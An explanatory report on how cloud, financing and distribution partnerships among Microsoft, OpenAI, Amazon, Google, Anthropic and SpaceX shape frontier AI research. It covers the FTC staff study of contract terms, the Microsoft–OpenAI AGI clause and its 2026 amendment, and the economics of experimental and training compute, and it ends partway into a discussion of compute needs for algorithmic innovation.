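# How Compute, Financing and Distribution Partnerships Shape Frontier AI Research

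## The resources a frontier developer needs and who supplies them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). These developers need four resources. Research talent means the scientists and engineers who find better methods and get them working. Compute is the processing used to build or run models. Capital pays for talent and compute, often long before any revenue arrives. Distribution is how a model reaches users, through channels such as apps, devices, office software and cloud marketplaces.

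Google supplies most of these resources itself. OpenAI and Anthropic started with talent and obtained much of the rest from larger companies, above all from cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out computing capacity. The first big partnership began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained in the announcement that its research required "a lot of capital for computational power". It thought that building a product to cover the cost would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. OpenAI later released a product anyway, ChatGPT, and relied exclusively on Microsoft's cloud investments to build the technology behind it, according to the Associated Press in *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026). The article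 adds that Microsoft relied on OpenAI's technology for its own assistant, Copilot.

### From research idea to released model

Work on a new model starts with small experiments. When a researcher suspects that a change to the network's design, the mix of training data or the learning procedure will help, the team trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares them. If the result looks good, they repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because many changes that help a small model don't help a large one. Experimental compute is the compute used for these trial runs, none of which produces a released model. Talent probably matters most at this stage, because researchers have to choose which ideas to test and notice when a good result is an accident. But compute limits how many ideas a team can test in a week, and the developer needs capital to pay for the tests before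 there is anything to sell.

Next comes the large training run, or pretraining, in which the model learns from text and other data. Training compute is the compute used in the run that produces a given model. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), for which staff obtained internal documents from five companies, illustrates the scale with Meta's 2024 model Llama 3. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word), or about 112 million novels' worth of text. Engineers split a calculation of this size across many chips that constantly exchange results, so the building's networking, cooling and power supply matter as well as the number of chips.

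In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected that to rise to $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. In a document obtained by the FTC, one cloud provider wrote that the quality of results across many tasks was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". Cloud providers have an interest in that view because they sell computing, but developers' own spending also supports it.

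A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing text but needs further training, called fine-tuning, to follow instructions well. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several of the model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Ranking is slow, and developers often hand it to contractors. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This needs fewer human rankers but much more compute. Distribution can help even before a developer has a model to distribute, because a company with a large platform can train on what its users post, as Meta did with public photos and text from Facebook and Instagram.

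Before release, the developer tests the model's capabilities, checks for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and trains it further if the results are poor. Testing requires skilled staff, and compute when the tests involve long tasks that the model must complete on its own. It also requires capital, because the developer must keep covering costs while the unreleased model brings in no revenue.

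Serving users is the last step, and it is continuous. Every answer requires inference, which means running a trained model, whether for customers or for the developer's own research. Distribution matters most at this step. Anthropic (2026) reported that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, in April 2026. Popularity also strains a developer's compute, because the same finite stock has to serve customers and train the next models, as Axios pointed out in *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Anthropic admitted in April that growth in consumer use had hurt its reliability at peak hours. In May it rented a data centre from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI. On the day the deal was announced, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool,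 for paying subscribers.

Customers eventually pay for research. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to its stock-market listing prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Distribution can therefore bring in capital to buy compute, which can be used to develop a better model to distribute.

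Economists call inputs complementary when having more of one makes the others more productive, as when researchers get more done because they have more chips for their experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is close to zero, a brilliant team without chips makes almost no progress, but if it is high, the same team can make up for most of what it lacks. How much a partner's money can speed up AI research depends heavily on where the field lies between those two cases.

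### Effective compute

Two developers can spend the same amount of training compute and end up with very different models, because one of them has better methods. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute puts hardware and method on one scale:

E = C × A

Here C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a baseline. Suppose last year's model took 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and A = 1 for last year's methods. This year the developer uses four times as much compute, 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and its new methods reach any given level of performance with a third of the compute, so A = 3. Effective compute is then 4 × 3 = 12 times last year's, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. With the old methods, the developer would have needed twelve times last year's compute to train an equally good model.

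Because the two factors multiply, logarithms are a convenient way to divide the credit between them. In the example, compute accounts for ln 4 / ln 12, or about 56%, of the gain, and method accounts for the other 44%.

This divides credit for progress between A and C but doesn't explain how progress happens. The value of A depends on the baseline and on how performance is tested, and a method that triples efficiency at programming may do much less for translation. Some methods also help only in large models, so A changes with C and the credit can't be divided cleanly. C excludes the compute used for experiments, although researchers need it to find methods that raise A. A partner that supplies chips can therefore raise C directly and raise A by letting researchers test more ideas.

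### Who owns what

Nearly all of this work runs on accelerators, chips built for AI workloads. Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs) and pay manufacturers such as the Taiwanese firm TSMC to make them. The large cloud companies have their own chips: Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. According to the FTC, as of January 2025 anyone could buy an Nvidia or AMD chip, but the cloud companies' chips were available only through their clouds. Software narrows the choice further, because CUDA, the widely used platform for programming Nvidia's chips, doesn't work with other companies' chips.

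Google comes closest to owning all the resources it needs. It bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, and the combined team, Google DeepMind, builds Gemini. Google also designs TPUs, runs one of the three largest clouds, and can put a new model into products that people already use. Its parent company, Alphabet, recorded $13 billion of capital spending in the second quarter of 2024, mostly for servers and data centres. Google still rents some of its compute, however. SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting AI computing to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

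OpenAI gets most of its resources from a growing number of partners. For years it depended on Microsoft. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI (2026) agreed to use about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. (Announcements of this size usually measure compute by electrical power; a gigawatt, or GW, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) ABI Research, a technology research firm, puts the whole funding round at $110 billion, with $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Two months later Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced a looser version of their own agreement that lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider.

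Anthropic depends on a wider group of companies. It wrote in its prospectus that its ability to develop frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) lists the companies that have paid for it. Amazon has invested since 2023. Google holds about 14% of Anthropic and committed up to $40 billion more in April 2026. Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia committed $10 billion in late 2025.

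Anthropic trains and runs Claude on an equally mixed set of hardware, made up of Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic (2026) explained that this lets it match each job to the chip that suits it best. In Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025), Google Cloud's chief executive cited price and efficiency as reasons for using the TPUs. Moving jobs between such different chips takes work, and Anthropic says it spent years on the software that assigns them. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it has also begun to lease data centres that outside partners will build and manage, so that it relies less on cloud companies that compete with it.

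Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX already own infrastructure and are building up model research to go with it. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 for a reported $370 million, hired executives from the AI start-up Adept in 2024, and develops a family of models called Nova. Microsoft made a similar deal with the start-up Inflection that year. According to OpenAI, an October 2025 agreement also leaves Microsoft free to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) alone or with others. In 2019, OpenAI described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. Meta's own social networks provide data and a route to users, and the company let the public download Llama 3.

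SpaceX is unusual because it develops its own models, the Grok series, yet rents much of the capacity of its two very large data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, to competitors. In its prospectus, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), SpaceX presents the rentals as compatible with its own work, with Grok 5 in training at Colossus II. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the first Colossus to its other sites, and then rented it out. The two accounts are compatible, but if Bloomberg's is right, a company can own hundreds of thousands of accelerators and still struggle to use them together for its own model.

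### The main partnerships, 2019 to 2026

Three deal terms help in reading the list. A compute commitment is a contract to buy a stated amount of computing capacity, and the buyer must often pay even for capacity it doesn't use. A revenue share is a contractual right to a percentage of a partner's sales. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends much of the money on the supplier's products.

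| Date | Partners | What the developer received | What the partner received | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI, Microsoft | $1 billion | Role of exclusive cloud provider; preferred partner for selling the technology | OpenAI |
| 2023 | Anthropic, Google | $2.55 billion, according to press reports | Equity | FTC |
| 2023–2024 | Anthropic, Amazon | $8 billion; use of Amazon's AI chips | Equity; role of primary cloud and training partner | FTC |
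| October 2025 | Anthropic, Google | Up to one million TPUs, with well over 1 GW due in 2026 | Business worth tens of billions of dollars | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Freedom to develop some products with third parties | Freedom to pursue AGI independently | OpenAI |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia | $5 billion from Microsoft and $10 billion from Nvidia | $30 billion of business for Microsoft's cloud | Nolan; Anthropic |
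| February 2026 | OpenAI, Amazon | $50 billion, of which $35 billion is conditional; 2 GW of Trainium capacity | $100 billion of added cloud business over eight years; exclusive third-party cloud distribution of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Broadcom | Multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 | Anthropic's largest compute commitment to that date | Anthropic |
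| April 2026 | Anthropic, Amazon | $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion later; up to 5 GW | More than $100 billion of cloud business over ten years | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Freedom to sell all products on any cloud | Non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models through 2032; role of primary cloud partner | Microsoft |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, SpaceX | All of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | Anthropic; Willison |

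The companies' announcements sometimes differ in detail. In April 2026, Anthropic gave no exact size for its deal with Google and Broadcom, but a month later it put the deal at 5 GW. Anthropic's SpaceX announcement mentions only Colossus 1, whereas SpaceX's prospectus covers capacity at both Colossus sites. Anthropic also signed further deals with SpaceX up to October. Many of the figures are upper limits or promises. For example, Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon covers 5 GW, of which the two companies expected nearly 1 GW to be running by the end of 2026.

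## What the partnership contracts exchange

Announcements of these deals usually state how much money and how many gigawatts of computing capacity are involved. The contracts also specify who may see the developer's models and accounts, where the developer may sell, and how closely the two companies' engineers work together. Nearly all of these terms are confidential. The best public evidence is the FTC staff report of January 2025, which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

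### The FTC study

In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders to all five companies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers even when it isn't investigating a suspected offence. It asked for the agreements, internal papers on why the companies wanted them, analyses of their effect on competition, and evidence of how they worked in practice, for example in decisions about product releases. It chose these partnerships because press reports suggested they were the largest of their kind. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff added public information up to January 2025.

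Staff put the investments at $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google, or $24.3 billion in all, based on press reports and company statements. The Microsoft figure probably overstates what the company had paid by then. The Microsoft filing that staff cited refers to "total funding commitments" of $13 billion. Game Industry Library (2026), summarising a later filing, reports that Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of that by the end of 2025.

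Staff blacked out or anonymised anything in the published report that might reveal a trade secret, so for many findings they report only that "at least one" partnership contains some term. Readers often can't tell which one, and they can't reconstruct a complete contract. Staff also warned that three partnerships may not represent the rest of the industry, and they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

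The Commission voted 5–0 to release the report, according to the FTC press release, but two commissioners objected to part of it. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, dissented from section 5, where staff discuss how the partnerships might affect competition. He argued that a quick study of three deals couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry, and noted that staff themselves had said analyzing competitive effects was beyond the report's scope. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he wanted the Commission to keep watching in case large incumbents tried to control the AI companies that might otherwise challenge them.

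In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) joined that dissent. She thought the report described the partnerships in more detail than anything published before, though it was based on "snapshots". She suggested that later work might examine whether such contracts include terms that restrict free speech in consumer products.

Their objection doesn't undermine the account of the contract terms, which matters most here, but it is a useful warning. Staff had good evidence of what the companies agreed to and what their executives hoped to gain, but much less evidence of how the terms affected research. Claims about whether a term speeds research up or holds it back therefore rest mostly on reasoning about how the term works.

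### Equity, revenue share and consultation

In each partnership the provider invests capital in exchange for a claim on the developer's future value. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press reports cited by the FTC, so they profit if it grows but can't vote on who runs it. Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, with a reported cap of $92 billion. Equity suits research because the developer never has to repay it, so it can fund a training run that would be too risky to fund with a loan. The existing owners give up part of the company, and perhaps eventually all of it. Some of the companies' internal documents discussed a full takeover by the provider as a possibility, although others were less enthusiastic about the idea.

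Under a revenue share, the developer pays part of its sales revenue back to the provider. Press reports suggested that all three partnerships had one, and the documents confirmed this for more than one of them. Some reportedly cover sales through the developer's own application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Because the share is taken from sales, a developer owes it even in a year when it loses money. At a rate of 20%, a developer with $10 billion of covered sales would pay its partner $2 billion that it could have spent on compute. The share also gives the provider a reason to help the developer sell more.

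Consultation rights give the provider a say in the developer's decisions, or at least early knowledge of them. The FTC found that at least one partnership lets the provider's executives advise the developer, and that at least one entitles the provider to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. When it gave up the seat, a spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI. The investor Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

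Advance notice can help research, since a provider that knows about a large training run months ahead can have the chips ready. A provider's advice could also push a developer towards whatever sells best on the provider's cloud. Staff wrote that the providers had used their rights to differing extents, and the published passage on these rights gives no example of them changing a research decision.

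### Terms for using the cloud

An exclusivity clause stops a developer from renting computing elsewhere or from selling through other clouds. In exchange, the developer becomes the kind of customer a provider will design a data centre for. But if the provider runs short of capacity, a developer with no other permitted supplier can't easily make up the shortfall, so its experiments are delayed. The FTC cites Microsoft's statement to investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity", and an October 2024 report in *The Information*, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was supplying servers too slowly.

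Parity clauses, which are less familiar, require the developer to treat the partner's cloud at least as well as its own service. One provider said it sought the same models at the same time, the same features, equal prices, and equal commission for its sales staff. At least one partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before it was available on the partner's cloud, and from reserving a substantially better model for direct customers. Parity brings the developer more customers, but it can delay a release until both companies' systems are ready. Engineers who might have been working on the next model also have to help get the current one running on both.

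The contracts also commit developers to spending on compute. According to press reports collected by the FTC, Anthropic's September 2023 contract with Amazon required it to spend $4 billion over five years. Anthropic also had to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested. OpenAI's commitment was given only as "billions". Developers can use the capacity for training, answering customers or storage.

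The internal documents suggest that several companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although one provider had said publicly that separate teams handled them. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. That provider or another (staff don't say which) reasoned that it had little to lose, because if the developer ran out of money, the provider could rent the equipment to someone else or use it internally. This arrangement is circular financing, and staff concluded that the providers' investment was, to a significant extent, made in the form of computing.

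A guaranteed order can give researchers computing capacity sooner, because the provider can buy chips and start building before the developer has the revenue to pay for them. It also commits part of the research budget years in advance. If another company's chip turns out to be twice as good for some new method, the developer still owes the money to its original supplier.

Discounts are the easiest term to quantify. With a discount of d, a fixed budget buys 1/(1 − d) times as much computing. Google's public price list offered around 56% off certain GPU services to customers who committed for three years, which gave them nearly 2.3 times as many chip-hours for the same money. The FTC found that some discounts for partners were "significantly larger" than certain advertised ones. At a hypothetical 70% discount, the same money would buy 3.3 times as much. FTC staff didn't examine what other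 big customers had negotiated privately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the discount came from the partnership and how much from the size of the order.

Discounts for one customer can also leave less capacity for others. One provider wrote that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" who received steep discounts, and that this encouraged hoarding. In 2023 a provider admitted that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed a burst of GPU time but couldn't sign long contracts. So partnered developers may gain some of their speed by using chips that smaller companies would have used for their own research.

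### Licences, engineers and business data

Through intellectual-property rights, the provider gains knowledge from the developer. According to the FTC, several partnerships gave the provider access to the developer's core technology, sometimes with the right to test it or build products on it. This can include models, training methods and source code. Early in one partnership, the provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among possible collaborations. Such insights could spare it experiments that its partner had already paid for. In a blog post about its study, the FTC quoted a provider that hoped to "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining such models than by waiting for its own to mature.

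It is hard to tell whether this speeds up research overall. Fewer teams repeat the same failed experiments, which saves money when each large test costs millions. But executives at one provider agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. If a provider drops its own project for that reason, one fewer group is trying a different approach. The developer also has less to gain from a discovery that its partner can soon use.

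Either partner can supply training data to the other. At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's stronger models and planned to train its own models to imitate them. At least one developer wanted data from its provider's products. Cloud companies hold large amounts of text, images and video that a developer can't collect from the public web.

A licence doesn't transfer much without people to explain the material. At least one partnership provided for employees to work in the other company's teams, possibly for most of their working time. One company told the FTC that these embedded employees were "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. This seems plausible, since much of what a team learns in training a large model is which warning signs matter, and engineers rarely write all of that down. Another document proposed using senior engineers to speed up inference,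 help with training and study new model designs.

Provider engineers also helped the developers by meeting with them regularly to deal with problems that were blocking their work. An ordinary customer might have to pay extra for this level of service. A quick repair can save days during a training run on thousands of chips. However, senior engineers have less time to run experiments when they are teaching the partner.

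Finally, providers learned a lot about their partners' businesses. At least one provider could see customer numbers for the developer's own API, and one looked at weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data, which one of the five companies described as "very sensitive". Providers also learned what equipment their partners would want. One said internally that its partnership offered a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

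That forecast helps both sides. Data centres take years to plan, and one designed for the developer's next model will suit its research better than one designed for its last. Some of the companies also develop chips together for the same reason. But a provider that knows how fast its partner is growing, and how much computing it will soon need, can demand better terms in the next negotiation.

### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2023

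The Microsoft–OpenAI contract is the best documented of the three because the companies have repeatedly announced changes to it. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer built "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". According to material quoted by the FTC, Microsoft designed it specifically to train OpenAI's models and ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world.

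A dedicated machine is more useful to a research group than the same number of chips on the open market. OpenAI didn't have to compete with other customers for time on the machine, and the engineers could arrange the network for one kind of job. In 2020 OpenAI had hardly any products to sell, so it couldn't have paid for such a machine out of sales.

The companies extended the partnership in January 2023 and confirmed that Azure would run all of OpenAI's work, including its research. The value of Microsoft's licence became clear that November, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and that Microsoft also had the people, the compute and the data. The licence gave Microsoft an unusually strong claim on a supplier's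 research. But Nadella had good reason to sound confident in front of investors that week, and owning the rights to a method doesn't guarantee that a new team can use it well.

By 2025 the exclusivity had weakened to a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer Microsoft its new computing business before going to anyone else. In summer 2025 OpenAI agreed to run services on Google's cloud (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

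### The October 2025 restructuring and the AGI clause

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of it, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, or about ten times the total Microsoft had promised to invest. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had restricted OpenAI's choice of future suppliers. Microsoft's backlog of signed but unfulfilled contracts rose from $392 billion to $625 billion within a quarter, and OpenAI accounted for 45% of the new total, or about $281 billion, according to TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter*.

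Under an unusual term of the contract, Microsoft's most valuable rights would end once OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The October changes show roughly how the older version worked. An independent panel of experts would "now" have to verify a declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so OpenAI previously hadn't needed the panel's agreement. Microsoft's rights would "now" cover models built after AGI, so they hadn't before.

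This gave the companies opposing interests in the scientific judgement of whether OpenAI had reached AGI. By declaring that it had, OpenAI could cut Microsoft off from its best technology just when it became most valuable. Microsoft had a strong reason to dispute the claim, and since researchers don't agree on a test for AGI, the dispute could have lasted for years. The clause must also have made planning harder, because Microsoft was building data centres that would last well over a decade to serve a partner whose technology it might lose on a date nobody could predict.

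The panel ruled out a unilateral declaration of AGI, but Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, wrote that its verdict would "trigger major shifts" in how the companies shared technology and revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive licence, and Azure's position as the only cloud selling OpenAI's API, would also last until AGI.

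The companies set different terms for finished models and for the knowledge of how to make them. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its access to "research IP", defined as the confidential methods used in development, would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Research IP included models that OpenAI kept for internal use or research. It excluded the design of the models, their weights (the numbers that training produces) and the code for running and fine-tuning them, all of which Microsoft could keep using. Microsoft might therefore eventually have a finished model without the latest methods for building its successor. For a company that wants to do its own frontier research, losing access to those methods may well matter more than losing access to the model.

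Microsoft became free to pursue AGI independently, but according to OpenAI, if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies didn't publish the thresholds but described them as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Limits that high probably had little immediate effect on Microsoft's research, though they could have mattered within a few years if training runs kept growing at the same rate.

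### The April 2026 amendment

Those terms lasted six months. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's February 2026 deal to distribute Frontier through Amazon's cloud, but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. Microsoft and OpenAI then loosened their contract in April. The table compares the versions of the contract.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
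| Selling OpenAI's products | API products only on Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever is earlier | No change announced |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, with a total cap |
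| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | No change announced | Ended |

The amendment removed AGI from the main commercial terms. Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the licence became non-exclusive immediately, without waiting for the panel's verdict. Neither company mentioned the panel in April, and they didn't publicly revise the October terms for research methods, so the panel may still matter for those terms.

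Neither company published the percentage or the cap. Particle News, an aggregator of press reports, gives them as 20% and $38 billion. If both figures are right, the payments would stop once OpenAI's covered sales reached $190 billion ($38 billion ÷ 0.20), even if that happened before 2030. OpenAI could then use every further dollar of sales for its own costs, including research.

OpenAI's researchers benefit from these changes mostly indirectly. OpenAI can sell through whichever cloud its customers already use, and it can show lenders and investors a maximum bill. It can also describe a model as AGI without putting its payments to Microsoft in dispute. It still has to plan around Azure, because new products ship there first unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to. This is a weaker version of the parity terms the FTC described, but it could still delay a release.

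Microsoft gave up exclusivity and accepted a limit on its income from OpenAI. In return, it stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. No scientific finding, including one that AGI has arrived, can now end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft early or take away Microsoft's licence to the models before 2032. Microsoft can plan data centres more confidently because these terms no longer depend on when AGI arrives.

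### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-share payments, in the financial year that ended in June 2026. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the year's end. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports both figures from Microsoft's annual filing. In the next quarter, to September 2026, revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion, two-thirds above the previous year's quarterly average. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox.

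OpenAI can't have paid for all this with Microsoft's money. The $13 billion that Microsoft has promised since 2019 would cover just over half of one year's revenue, even if OpenAI had saved all of it until then. Most of the money probably came from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

Revenue alone doesn't show what Microsoft gains overall, because Microsoft has to buy the chips and power the buildings, and Prior points out that it doesn't disclose its profit margin on the business. The total also doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on research, since it combines all kinds of cloud services with the revenue share. It does show that Microsoft now depends on OpenAI too. OpenAI accounts for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). If OpenAI cut its research spending or moved its largest training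 runs to another cloud, Microsoft would lose part of the income that pays for its own data centres.

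## How developers use compute for research

OpenAI and Anthropic use the compute they get from partners to serve customers and do research. Most of the research compute goes to experiments that help a team decide how to train its next model.

### From a proposed change to a full training run

When a change makes small models more efficient to train, the team still has to predict whether it will help in a full run. The team therefore trains models with and without the change at several sizes and looks at how the difference develops. It usually compares their loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token of text. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as training compute increases:

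L(C) = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ

Here L₀ is the error that would remain however much compute the team used, and the team fits L₀, a and b to its small runs. The curve for the old method shows how much compute that method would need to match a model trained with the change. Dividing this by the compute the new model used gives the gain. A gain of 2 means the old method needs twice as much compute, and a gain below 1 means the change makes training less efficient.

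The table gives invented results for two changes. The last row extends each trend to a full run.

| Training compute (operations) | Gain from change X | Gain from change Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 10²¹ | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| 10²² | 1.45 | 1.24 |
| 10²⁶ (predicted) | 0.75 | 1.56 |

Change X would make the full run less efficient, even though it does much better in the small tests, because its gain shrinks by 15% with each tenfold increase in compute. Change Y shows little gain in the small tests, but that gain grows by 6% with each tenfold increase, so Y would cut the compute needed for the full run by about 36%.

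These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data. If Y's gain began to shrink by 5% per step after 10²² operations, Y would provide almost no benefit in the full run. A test at 10²⁴ operations would probably reveal the problem, because the gain there would be about 1.12 instead of the predicted 1.39. Training that test model would take 1% of the full run's compute.

The team then tries the surviving changes together, since two improvements can interfere with each other or fix the same problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of computing, says people in the field often call the experiments that prepare for a final run "derisking runs". The full run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a mistake that appears only at that size may waste much of the work. A cautious team therefore leaves out some promising changes that it hasn't had the capacity to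 check.

### What extra capacity buys

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the price of a training run with a formula that works equally well for an experiment:

cost = C / (3600 × s × u) × p

C is the number of operations, s is one chip's top speed in operations per second, u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and p is the hourly price of a chip. If s is 10¹⁵, u is one third and p is $2, the test at 10²⁴ operations takes about 833,000 chip-hours and costs $1.7 million, while the full run at 10²⁶ costs $167 million. These values of s, u and p are all close to or within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume.

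With 1,000 chips, the test lasts 35 days. A team with 10,000 chips can run ten such tests side by side in the same 35 days. It can also give all the chips to one test at a time and finish each in three and a half days. Ten tests in a row still take 35 days, but now the team can use each result to choose the next test. (In practice the chips lose some time exchanging results, so the faster schedule gets a little less done.)

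More capacity also lets a developer test ideas at closer to full scale. A test run of 10²⁵ operations uses a tenth of the compute of a full run of 10²⁶, so a developer that tests ten ideas at that scale uses as much compute on tests as on the model it releases. A developer with less capacity has to extrapolate further from smaller tests.

The largest developers have enough computing capacity to run many large tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) expresses capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used accelerator. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. One million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's. All of these estimates include the chips that serve users.

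The ranking is uncertain, especially at the top, where the estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI's figure is based on the electrical power it disclosed, which rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Anthropic's figure depends largely on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small.

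### Methods that small tests can't settle

Some methods need a lot of hardware even for a brief test. ZeRO, a technique from 2020, saves memory by dividing the data stored during training among many chips. It doesn't change the mathematics of training, so engineers can check the result without training a whole model. But to find out whether ZeRO is fast enough, they have to run it on many chips at once.

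Reinforcement learning is hard to test on small models. A small model may never succeed at a long programming task, so training has no successful attempts to reinforce. Developers therefore need to test on a model nearly as capable as the one they plan to train. Each attempt also takes time because the model writes one token after another. Extra chips allow more attempts at once but don't make a single attempt much shorter.

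OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5 in 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute. A shortage of time may explain this. Scaling up post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) would have taken more time and compute, and OpenAI probably chose not to wait because of competition. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably still took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. The size of a final run can therefore be a poor guide to how much compute a company's researchers are using.

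### How much compute past innovations needed

Published papers give some idea of how much computing it takes to invent a new method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, including methods carried over from earlier versions. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, chose the two model families because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail.

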